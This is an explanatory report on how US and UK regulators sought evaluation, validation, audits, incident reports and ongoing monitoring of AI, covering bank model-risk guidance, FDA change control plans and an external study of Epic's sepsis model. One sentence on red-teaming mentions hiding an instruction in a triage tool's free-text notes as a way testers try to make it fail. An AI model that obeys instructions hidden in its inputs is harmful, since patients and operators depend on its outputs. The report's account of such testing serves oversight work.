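# What US and UK regulators asked for in evaluating AI systems and detecting their failures

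## What regulators meant by evaluating and monitoring AI

An evaluation of an AI system is any planned procedure that produces evidence about what the system can do, what it does, or what effects it has. Running a program on a thousand past cases and counting its mistakes is an evaluation, and so is an experiment comparing doctors who have the program with doctors who do not. In the early 2020s, regulators, governments and legislatures in the United States and the United Kingdom began asking for such evidence from the banks, hospitals, employers and technology companies that build or use AI. They also wanted a way to detect failures in systems already in use, which testing before release cannot provide.

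Bank supervisors asked for validation, the US car safety regulator for crash reports, New York City for bias audits, and the White House for red-teaming. These bodies had different jobs, and their terms refer to different activities. A system can do well in one and badly in another.

Suppose a hospital buys a triage tool, software that takes a patient's symptoms, pulse, temperature and medical history on arrival in the emergency department and gives an urgency score from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper setting out the UK government's plans for AI, includes automated triage among its examples. The government's concern was that if such a tool gives bad advice and a patient is harmed, it is unclear who is liable, and the patient may struggle to get redress.

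### Why ordinary software testing was not enough

If a programmer had written the triage tool by hand, its code would contain lines such as "if blood oxygen is below 90%, score 1". A tester could read each line, try values on either side of the threshold, and repeat these checks after every change to the code. With a machine-learning tool, a training procedure takes the records of, say, 200,000 earlier patients and adjusts a great many numbers inside the model until its scores resemble the ones in the records. No one writes out the resulting behaviour, so a tester can't check it line by line against what the programmer meant.

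A tool that learns from records also learns their flaws. If nurses in those years tended to underrate chest pain in women, the tool will probably do the same, and this will count as success in a test that compares its scores with the nurses' scores. The tester lacks ground truth, meaning the real outcome or the agreed correct answer against which to check a system's output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in an appendix to its voluntary guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), that ground truth for AI systems may not exist or may not be available. Triage comes close to this situation. If the tool scores a patient 1 and the patient is treated at once and recovers, no record can show whether the same patient would have got worse in the waiting room.

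Testers also cannot list every possible input in advance, because patients describe symptoms in their own words, in several languages and sometimes wrongly. Engineers can prove mathematically that some conventional programs meet their requirements, a technique called formal verification. But NIST conceded in a July 2025 outline for a testing standard that this is generally not achievable for large models, and that test results will often show tendencies or likelihoods instead of definite measures. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study from NIST's AI testing centre, that AI systems typically vary in their output under identical input conditions, so repeating a test may give a different result.

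A learned system can get worse while its code stays the same, whereas conventional software that passes its tests today will mostly pass them next year if nobody changes it. This can happen through drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that can degrade its performance. For example, a hospital system's inputs change if a care home opens nearby and the average patient is suddenly ten years older. The relationship between inputs and outcomes changes if a new virus causes mild breathlessness a few hours before collapse, because the same symptom now predicts a worse outcome.

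A final, newer difficulty arises when a vendor builds the triage tool on a large language model, a general system that also drafts contracts and helps with homework. The model's developer cannot test every use, and often does not know what they all are. The hospital knows its own use but cannot see how the developer trained the model. The UK government noted that a defect in one such model could quickly affect every product built on it, and that these models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. Even so, in March 2023 it considered specific regulation of them premature.

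### Five demands on one tool

The most familiar demand is for a test before use. The vendor runs the tool on the arrival records of past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows, then counts how many of the dangerously ill it scored as able to wait and how many of the well it sent to the front. NIST asks for test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and suggests breaking the results down by group. This takes a lot of patients. If 1 arrival in 100 is dangerously ill, a test on 2,000 past patients contains about 20 such people. One more missed patient raises the miss rate by five percentage points, and splitting the 20 by sex leaves about ten in each group. The miss rate also needs a comparison, since a tool that misses one in ten may be better or worse than the nurses were without it.

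Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or do harm. For the triage tool, they might enter contradictory symptoms, describe a heart attack as indigestion, or hide an instruction in the free-text notes. Finding a failure proves that it is possible, but doesn't show how often real patients will trigger it. If a week of testing finds no failures, that may only mean that these testers were not clever enough to cause one.

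In *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), four UK regulators explained that they care about the whole process behind a decision, including any human review, and not only about how the algorithm works. A test of the software alone cannot show, for example, whether a tired nurse in an emergency department will accept every score the system gives or ignore them all.

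Bank supervisors and many engineers use "validation" to mean an independent check that a system works well enough for a stated use, usually by people who did not build it. NIST's definition, taken from the international standards body ISO, ties validation to "a specific intended use or application", so a triage tool that passed for adults has not passed for children. NIST adds that the people who validate a system should ideally not be those who ran the tests. An outsider can discover that the vendor dropped patients with incomplete records from the test, or that some test patients were also in the training data, which inflates the result. But outsiders often work from the same historical records, so gaps in those records affect their checks too. Somebody also has to decide what "well enough" means. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should accept, and leaves that to laws,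 sector rules and the organisation itself.

Ongoing monitoring means checking whether a system in use still performs as expected. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers, sort it into six kinds, and the triage tool could need all of them. They cover whether the tool still scores patients correctly, whether it stays online, how nurses use it, whether an attacker can fool it, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects patients at large. Most people have only the first in mind, and that alone is hard. The hospital can see within days that its patients are older or that the tool gives more 1s than it used to, but these changes may be harmless. To know whether the scores are wrong, the hospital needs to know what happened to its patients, and one it sent home may die weeks later in another town. The report draws on research that found ground-truth labels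 after release "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Privacy adds to the difficulty, because a hospital is least free to share the records that would help most.

An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, a defined kind of harm. For example, a nurse might report that the tool gave a 4 to a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The report can include details that an average hides, such as what the patient said and what the screen showed, and an authority that receives reports from forty hospitals may see a pattern that no single hospital could. Incident reports cannot provide a rate unless somebody also counts the patients whom the tool scored without mishap. They also depend on a person noticing a problem, suspecting the software, and being willing to report it. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops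 complained that incentives to report were weak and that they did not know which reports to send where. Some harms never become incidents. For example, if the tool makes women wait ten minutes longer on average, no individual woman has anything to report.

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, with a reported finding. It overlaps with validation, and outsiders can do either. A validator checks whether the tool works for its use, while an auditor checks whether the tool, or the hospital using it, meets the criteria. For example, an auditor may find that a hospital has an excellent monitoring policy but that staff don't use the monitoring dashboard. According to the DRCF, audits range from reading governance documents, through testing outputs, to inspecting a system's inner workings. What an auditor can examine depends on access. In 2021, journalists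 at the *Wall Street Journal* examined TikTok's recommendations without the company's help by setting up 100 automated accounts to watch videos. Outsiders could not test a hospital's internal triage tool this way. The DRCF also heard that organisations were reluctant to co-operate, that too little was sometimes done after a bad finding, and that outside fields such as health and aviation there were few specific rules on what to audit against. It concluded that audits without agreed standards provide advice rather than assurance.

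"Assurance" is the UK government's term for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted, and it covers all the activities above. The government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists risk assessments, bias audits, compliance audits and formal verification as forms of assurance. In a blog post, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, distinguished compliance assurance, which compares a system with existing standards, from risk assurance, which is an open-ended inquiry into how the system works (CDEI, 2021). People called both "audit". For the triage tool, a compliance audit might check whether the miss rate is below 5% in every age group, while a risk audit would look for problems nobody has thought of. Passing the compliance audit is little evidence that the tool has no such problems. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of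 AI*, argues that AI auditors have much to learn from financial accounting and safety engineering, which have a much longer history of auditing.

### Who could ask, and with what force

In the United States, Congress passed no general law on testing AI in these years. Instead, sector regulators could each make demands about AI in their own fields: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for cars, and the Federal Reserve and its fellow supervisors for banks. NIST works across all fields but cannot enforce anything it publishes on AI. A president can issue executive orders, which direct federal agencies but can reach private companies only through powers Congress has already granted. A successor can cancel them, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's October 2023 order on testing the largest models.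 States and cities can also pass their own laws. An Ohio hospital with a triage tool might therefore deal with the FDA (if the tool counts as a medical device) and with Ohio, but could choose whether to follow NIST's guidance.

The UK chose on purpose to have no AI regulator. In the white paper of March 2023 the UK government asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own remits:

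- a system should work safely and reliably, and withstand attack, for as long as it is in use
- people should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI and, as far as the risk warrants, how the system reaches its results
- a system should not discriminate unfairly or undercut anyone's legal rights
- it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use
- people should have a way to challenge a harmful decision

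The UK government proposed to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It argued that a chatbot sorting complaints for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. The medical chatbot would come under the medicines and devices regulator (the MHRA), the Information Commissioner's Office for patient data, and equality law for any bias. The principles initially had no statutory force. Ministers expected to add a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them, but only if monitoring showed a need. The principles also created no new rights for people harmed by AI. The government admitted that many regulators might lack the necessary technical expertise.

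The competition regulator, one of the four in the DRCF, could use its existing powers to require a company to hand over data and code and to compel people to attend interviews. The UK institute that began testing advanced models in November 2023 had no comparable power and relied on the companies' agreement.

Testing before release could therefore be required by a binding rule, recommended in guidance or promised voluntarily by a company. Breaking a binding rule brings a penalty or keeps the product off the market. Guidance describes what an authority considers good practice. Only concern for its reputation holds a company to a voluntary promise. Seven AI companies made such a promise at the White House in July 2023, agreeing to test their systems before release.

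Guidance from a supervisor that inspects a bank every year can carry nearly as much weight as a rule. NIST has no such power over anyone, and *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) describes its framework as voluntary. Yet Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI, expected that such guidance could have enormous influence by setting de facto standards. NIST also extended the framework with a companion document on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, which it wrote partly to carry out the 2023 order and lists on its web page, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025).

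Regulators consistently asked for evaluations before there were settled methods for doing them. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) set out six priorities, including regulatory requirements "that can be assured against", meaning requirements precise enough to check. In August 2026 NIST was still inviting comments on the first public draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a general method for designing evaluations.

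### Main demands, 2020–2024

| Date | Who asked | What for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | US car safety regulator | Reports of crashes involving automated driving | Binding order |
| December 2021 | CDEI | Standards and a profession for AI assurance | Policy roadmap |
| December 2021 | New York City | Bias audits of hiring software | Binding law, enforced from July 2023 |
| January 2023 | NIST | Measurement and management of AI risks | Voluntary guidance |
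| March 2023 | UK government | Five principles for existing regulators to apply | Policy without statutory force |
| May 2023 | Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority | Independent validation of banks' models | Supervisory expectation |
| July 2023 | White House | Testing of AI systems before release | Voluntary promises by seven companies |
| October 2023 | US president | Safety test results for the largest models | Executive order, revoked January 2025 |
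| July 2024 | NIST | Attention to risks specific to generative AI | Voluntary guidance |
| August 2024 | California legislature | Safety plans and incident reports for the largest models | Bill, vetoed in September |
| December 2024 | US Food and Drug Administration | Advance plans for changes to AI medical devices | Guidance |

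## Validation rules for bank models

US bank supervisors were asking banks to validate their models years before most regulators asked anything about AI. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, price trades, flag suspicious payments and work out how much capital to hold against losses. A flawed model can repeat one mistake across thousands of loans before anyone notices. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing this risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017.

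The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A neural network that estimates a borrower's chance of default fits that definition, so the guidance covered machine learning without amendment.

### What SR 11-7 asked for

The OCC's *Bulletin 2011-12* (2011) divides the validation of a bank's model, such as one that scores applicants for personal loans, into three parts: evaluating its conceptual soundness, analysing outcomes, and ongoing monitoring.

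A model is conceptually sound if its design makes sense for the job. The validator reads the developers' documentation and asks why they chose these variables and these past loans. If all the loans date from years of low unemployment, the validator will ask how the score is supposed to work in a recession.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened afterwards. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 40 should default. The count would usually fall between about 28 and 52 by chance, so 70 defaults would need explaining. The formula may be wrong, or a recession may have hit all the borrowers at once. Banks also back-test the model by running it on an earlier period whose results they already know.

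For ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether its customers, its products and the economy still resemble the conditions for which it built the model.

SR 11-7's central principle was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve described as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. It depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. Validators whose bonuses depend on launching the model on time have the wrong incentives, those who can't follow the mathematics will miss errors, and those the head of lending can ignore won't get errors fixed.

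The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell compared the old and new US guidance in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review each model at least once a year, boards or their delegates were to review model risk policies annually, and banks could tie validators' pay to the quality of their validations. None of this was formally binding, but the text referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations", and banks could not be sure what an examiner would do if they departed from it.

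### What supervisors asked about AI

In 2021 five US agencies asked the public whether banks needed more than these rules for AI. They were the three bank supervisors, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the credit union regulator. Their *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Federal Register, set a 1 June deadline for comments. According to the CFPB's *Agencies seek wide range of views*, the agencies wanted to know how banks used AI in fraud prevention, personalised services and lending, how banks controlled it, and whether any clarification would help. The request created no new duties.

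The UK's counterpart to SR 11-7 is the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), a statement of expectations from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The PRA published it on 17 May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It covers only firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The PRA set out five principles for them:

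- identify every model, keep an inventory, and rank the models by importance and complexity
- have the board decide how much model risk to accept, and make a named senior manager answerable for the whole system
- test each model before use, on past data and on plausible future conditions
- have people independent of the developers validate the model, and revalidate it periodically
- adjust, restrict or replace a model that performs badly

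The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* applies to every kind of model and mentions AI in only a few places. When banks rank a model's complexity, which affects how much validation it gets, they may consider its use of unstructured data such as social-media feeds, how hard it is to explain, and its potential for bias. The PRA also worried that a model that recalibrates itself could become very different over a year, even if each adjustment was too small to need a test. It therefore says banks should test the accumulated change by comparing the model's outputs before and after it with what actually happened.

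For AI, the most important difference between the US and UK rules is probably how they define a model. SR 11-7 covered only methods that produce quantitative estimates. The UK definition includes qualitative output. The PRA explained in *PS6/23* (2023), its reply to the consultation, that it wanted to cover systems that recommend products to customers and other AI whose output is not a number. Under that definition, a language model that sorts complaints would also count.

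The PRA had asked whether its principles were sufficient for AI. Of the 26 respondents, 11 answered, and they broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient. Many of the respondents were presumably firms that would have had to follow any extra rules, which makes this agreement less persuasive. Several also said it would be hard to explain AI models and to oversee those that change often.

### One monitoring check, worked through

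The PRA leaves it to each bank to choose its monitoring statistics and thresholds. A common choice in credit scoring is the population stability index, which measures how far the mix of applicants has moved since the bank built the model. The bank divides the scores into bands and notes what share of applicants fell into each band at the start (expected) and what share falls there now (actual). Then it adds up, over all the bands:

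(actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors are both positive if a band's share has grown and both negative if it has shrunk. Each band's contribution is therefore zero or more, so a rise in one band can't cancel out a fall in another.

Take a model with two bands. When the bank built it, half the applicants scored low and half scored high. Now 70% score low.

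| Band | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.336 | 0.067 |
| High scores | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.169 |

The index is about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 is worth checking, and anything higher means a major shift. These cut-offs don't account for sample size. With ten bands and only 100 new applicants, random variation alone produces an index of roughly 0.09 on average.

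After an alarm, the bank has to find out whether it has advertised to a new group, a data feed has broken, or the economy has changed. If the model's performance has also fallen below the bank's threshold, the PRA expects the bank to tell the model's owner, users, validators and senior management promptly, and to track the repair in the inventory. Meanwhile, the bank can monitor more often, switch to an alternative model, or add a margin to the model's output by hand. It can also restrict or ban some uses of the model. The lasting fix is to recalibrate or rebuild the model.

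The index can't show whether the model is wrong. Say the model predicts that 8% of low scorers and 2% of high scorers will default. After the shift to 70/30, the bank should expect 6.2% of its applicants to default instead of 5%. If low scorers still default at 8% and high scorers at 2%, the model is as accurate as before, and the bank has riskier applicants. Now suppose the mix stays at 50/50 but a large local employer closes, and 16% of low scorers default. The index is zero, even though low scorers default at twice the rate the model predicted. Of the kinds of drift described earlier, the index detects a change in inputs but not a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

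Banks use it anyway because they can calculate it on the day the applications arrive, while defaults take months or years to appear.

### Why this suits credit scores better than chatbots

Credit scoring is close to an ideal case for outcomes analysis because the model predicts a definite event, the bank's own accounts record whether it happened, and a large lender sees thousands of cases a year. Hospitals rarely get such clear results. Even lenders have incomplete data, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

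When a language model summarises customers' complaints, no later outcome shows whether a summary was right. The bank can pay people to grade a sample, but that is slow and graders disagree. The stability index has no obvious use here, because complaints don't come in score bands. Conceptual soundness is harder to assess, because a language model has no short list of chosen variables, such as income, for a validator to question.

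Most banks would buy such a model from a vendor, which adds to the difficulty. The PRA expects a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor's model meets the bank's own validation standards. But after banks complained that they could not always get full documentation, the PRA acknowledged that vendors have no obligation to disclose proprietary information. It settled for documentation good enough to validate the bank's use of the model, plus monitoring against the bank's own outcomes.

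That compromise works well for a bought-in credit score, because the bank can see who defaulted even if it can't see the formula. With a vendor's language model, the bank often can't see the internals and has no record of outcomes to check against. The vendor may also update the model, and the bank's validation then applies to a version its staff no longer use.

### The US guidance of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three US agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept the three parts of validation and the principle of effective challenge, but loosened much of the rest. They dropped the annual review and the advice on validators' pay. Validators now need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the agencies wrote that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on where validators sit in the organisation.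 If a business need is urgent, a bank may use a model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" methods and expect the guidance to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions such as sending a payment) from the guidance, on the grounds that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning, so it applies to a neural network that scores loan applicants but not to a language model that reads their bank statements.

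The agencies also stated that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they added in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its loan model can no longer object on that ground alone, and would presumably have to show that the omission was unsafe or broke a law.

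The agencies said they revised the guidance to reflect fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and to fit the effort to each bank's risks. They gave a weaker reason for leaving out generative AI, which is that it is new and changing fast. Banks understand such models least, which is an argument for checking them more. However, the guidance assumes numerical estimates and measurable outcomes, so it would have suited generative AI poorly. The agencies still expect banks to manage these systems, and a bank's general risk management is supposed to determine the controls on anything the guidance doesn't cover.

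Critics objected that this leaves banks to work out the hardest part alone. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, makes this complaint and points to agentic AI in particular. It cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. There must have been very few such lawsuits in 2021, so the percentage gives little indication of how many banks face one. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued more narrowly that banks still have to confront the risks. Harker (2026) was less worried, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

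*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that by September, state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for supervisors to criticise banks, arguing that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

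### The promised request, and what came instead

When the OCC announced SR 26-2 in *Model Risk Management* (2026), it said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC repeated the phrase in its risk report that spring, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The agencies do not appear to have published the request by early December 2026.

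Examiners did not wait for it and by June were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group of state bank regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use.

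On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence" following an executive order that autumn. The framework is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It suggests ranking a system by what could go wrong and how much a human oversees it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

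The framework adapts the older ideas. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarizes it as letting banks adjust how often and how independently they validate systems that give varying answers or that a vendor keeps updating. Monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. This addresses a weakness of outcomes analysis, since an agent can be right 9,999 times and then send a large payment to the wrong account. But the framework sets no expectations for banks, and they do not break any rule by ignoring it.

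### The UK kept its principles and looked for gaps

The PRA had meanwhile been checking how banks applied SS1/23 to AI. On 20 and 22 October 2025, it met chief risk officers from 21 firms, according to its notice (PRA, 2025). The PRA's slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), record several problems it had found.

Some banks did not follow their own rules for ranking models by complexity. A bank's policy might require every AI model to be ranked at least medium, while its inventory lists AI models as low. The ranking affects how closely the bank validates and monitors a model, so ranking a model too low can weaken every later check.

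Banks' policies also generally set no firm limits on how often to check a model. The PRA warned that checking every six months may not be enough for a model that keeps recalibrating itself. Because a model's performance could collapse too quickly for the bank to fix it, the PRA suggested that banks approve fallback models in advance and, in extreme cases, have a kill switch.

The PRA concluded that the tools banks use to explain AI models are likely to mislead. Methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input, such as income or age, contributed to a prediction. They rely on the assumption that the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real customers. People with higher incomes, for example, also tend to have larger savings. PRA researchers tested the tools on data for which they knew the inputs' true order of importance. In at least one combination of tool and model, the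 tool ranked the 35th most important input second.

This matters for effective challenge because a validator who asks why the model rejected an applicant may get a confident but wrong answer. It also casts doubt on SR 26-2, in which the US agencies suggested six months later that "interpretability measures" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind some models. The agencies offered comparison with other models as an alternative, which looks safer given the PRA's evidence.

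Earlier that month, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) brought together model risk managers from 10 banks and building societies. It reported that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how the firms classified, listed, monitored and validated models. Consultancies sell help with such gaps, but the PRA had also found several of them.

The PRA has not turned these findings into new rules for AI. The Bank of England's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026), a letter to ministers dated 1 April, says the PRA intends to build on the model risk principles during the year. It also reports that most participants in separate roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. Since 16 April, the day before the US agencies replaced SR 11-7, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) has required firms with approved internal models to also assess their stress-test models, which estimate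 losses in a severe downturn, against SS1/23. The only change to SS1/23 itself, set out in the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), was to an introductory paragraph unrelated to AI.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, took the later UK steps. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services*, which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervision and from a scheme in which firms test AI live. Guidance on AI agents followed in November. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA worries most about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments. Firms have to work out which of those activities need FCA authorisation.

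## Checking medical AI after approval

Outcomes analysis works well for bank loans but is harder in a hospital, because doctors act on a prediction and may change the outcome. Medical device regulators also concentrated on whether to let a product onto the market, whereas bank supervisors expected ongoing monitoring as early as 2011.

In the United States the FDA makes that decision. It "clears" most AI devices, which means it has judged them about as safe and effective as a device already on sale, often without a new trial on patients. In Great Britain the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the rules, and private firms called approved bodies certify the riskier devices. Makers of most devices in Class I, the lowest class, declare for themselves that their devices comply. Both systems suit a product that stays the same after it goes on sale, such as an artificial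 hip. But the maker of an AI tool will want to retrain it on new data, and drift can occur even if the maker changes nothing.

### What the FDA and the MHRA asked for

In 2019 the FDA proposed handling retraining through a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer sets out in its original application which changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again. In February 2020 the FDA authorised software that guides users through a heart ultrasound, and its application included such a plan.

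The FDA's *AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device Action Plan* (2021) promised draft guidance on these plans within the year. It also promised work on good machine learning practice, what to tell users, methods for finding bias, and monitoring devices in use. The promise on monitoring was the vaguest. Manufacturers and others had asked what reference data they should measure performance against, how much of the oversight each party should do, and how much data the FDA wanted. The FDA replied that it would work with companies already running pilots.

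Congress wrote change control plans into law before the draft guidance on them came out in April 2023. The final guidance came out in December 2024.

In October 2021 the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada jointly published ten non-binding principles, set out in the MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). Several concern testing before release. For example, manufacturers should keep test data independent of training data, including by patient and hospital, and should test how well clinicians perform with the software as well as how well it performs alone. The tenth principle is that it should be possible to monitor deployed models in real use, with controls on the risks of retraining. It doesn't specify how often to check the models, against what ground truth, or who should do it.

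### A change control plan for an X-ray tool

The FDA's final guidance asks for three things in a plan: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Take an invented tool that flags chest X-rays showing a possible collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads those first. The FDA has cleared it for adults and for scanners from two makers. The manufacturer expects hospitals to buy scanners from a third maker, and its plan might look like this:

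| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer commits to |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the model so that it also works on the third maker's scanners |
| Test | Run the new version on 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,200 without, all from the new scanners and from hospitals that supplied no training data, then repeat the test on the old scanners |
| Pass mark | On new scanners, sensitivity (the share of collapsed lungs flagged) must be above 90% even at the bottom of its 95% confidence interval. On old scanners, it may fall by at most two percentage points. Similar limits apply to false alarms |
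| Monitoring | Compare flags with radiologists' final reports, and return to the old version if sensitivity over the latest 200 confirmed cases drops below 88% |

Using the tool on children would need a new application. So would letting it clear X-rays without a radiologist, even though that might not require any change to the code.

Suppose the retrained version flags 282 of the 300 collapsed lungs on the new scanners, or 94%. The confidence interval runs from about 91% to 96%, so the version passes. With 280, the interval would have started just below 90% and the version would have failed. But its sensitivity on the old scanners has dropped from 95% to 91%, because the retraining shifted the model towards the new images, so the manufacturer can't release it. The manufacturer can retrain and try again, but if it keeps using the same test images, a version will eventually pass by luck.

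This monitoring can detect failures late or miss them. A hospital that sees ten collapsed lungs a month needs 20 months to collect 200 cases. Twenty such hospitals together need only a month, but pooling their data can hide a bad site. If sensitivity is 94% at nineteen hospitals and 50% at the twentieth, the pooled figure is still about 92%, which prompts no action. The radiologists' reports are also imperfect ground truth. If radiologists look less carefully at X-rays the tool hasn't flagged, they will miss some of the collapsed lungs that the tool missed, and the tool will seem better than it is.

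### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a medical prediction tool in these years involved software that the FDA had never reviewed. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic patient records, offered hospitals a model that uses a patient's record to estimate their risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic had reported good results, but the model was proprietary and few outsiders had checked it.

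Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They reviewed the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis from standard clinical criteria and diagnosis codes, then checked whether the model's score had reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended, before the sepsis began.

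The researchers measured the model's discrimination, or how well it separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't, using the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

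At the threshold of 6, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It also raised an alert in 6,128 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, or 17%. A patient with sepsis was about twice as likely to set off an alert as a patient without it. But stays without sepsis were 14 times as common, so only 843 of the 6,971 alerts, or 12%, were correct.

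Even if the model had caught 80% of the sepsis cases, with the same false alarm rate, three in four alerts would still have been false. For half the alerts to be right without a change in sensitivity, the false alarm rate would have had to fall from 17% to about 2%.

Many of the true alerts were also of little use, because doctors had already recognised the sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or about one for every 38 alerts.

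Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, since a threshold that misses fewer cases also gives more false alarms, and the area under the curve already covers every threshold. Retraining the model on a hospital's own records might help, and Epic later released a revised version that allows this. The study covered only one hospital system and used one definition of sepsis, so other hospitals could get better or worse results.

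The FDA had not reviewed the model because a 2016 US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, provided that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. It was doubtful that a proprietary sepsis score met that condition. FDA guidance issued in September 2022 treats software as a device if it analyses patient data to warn of sepsis, and in April 2024 the FDA authorised an AI sepsis test from another company, Prenosis. Change control plans and the FDA's other demands affect only products that companies submit to the FDA.

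### Why hospitals can miss such failures

Michigan did find one problem with the model while it was happening. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 because Covid-19 had changed its patients so much that the model was raising spurious alerts. Too many alerts annoy staff, who complain, but a hospital has to look for missed cases to find them.

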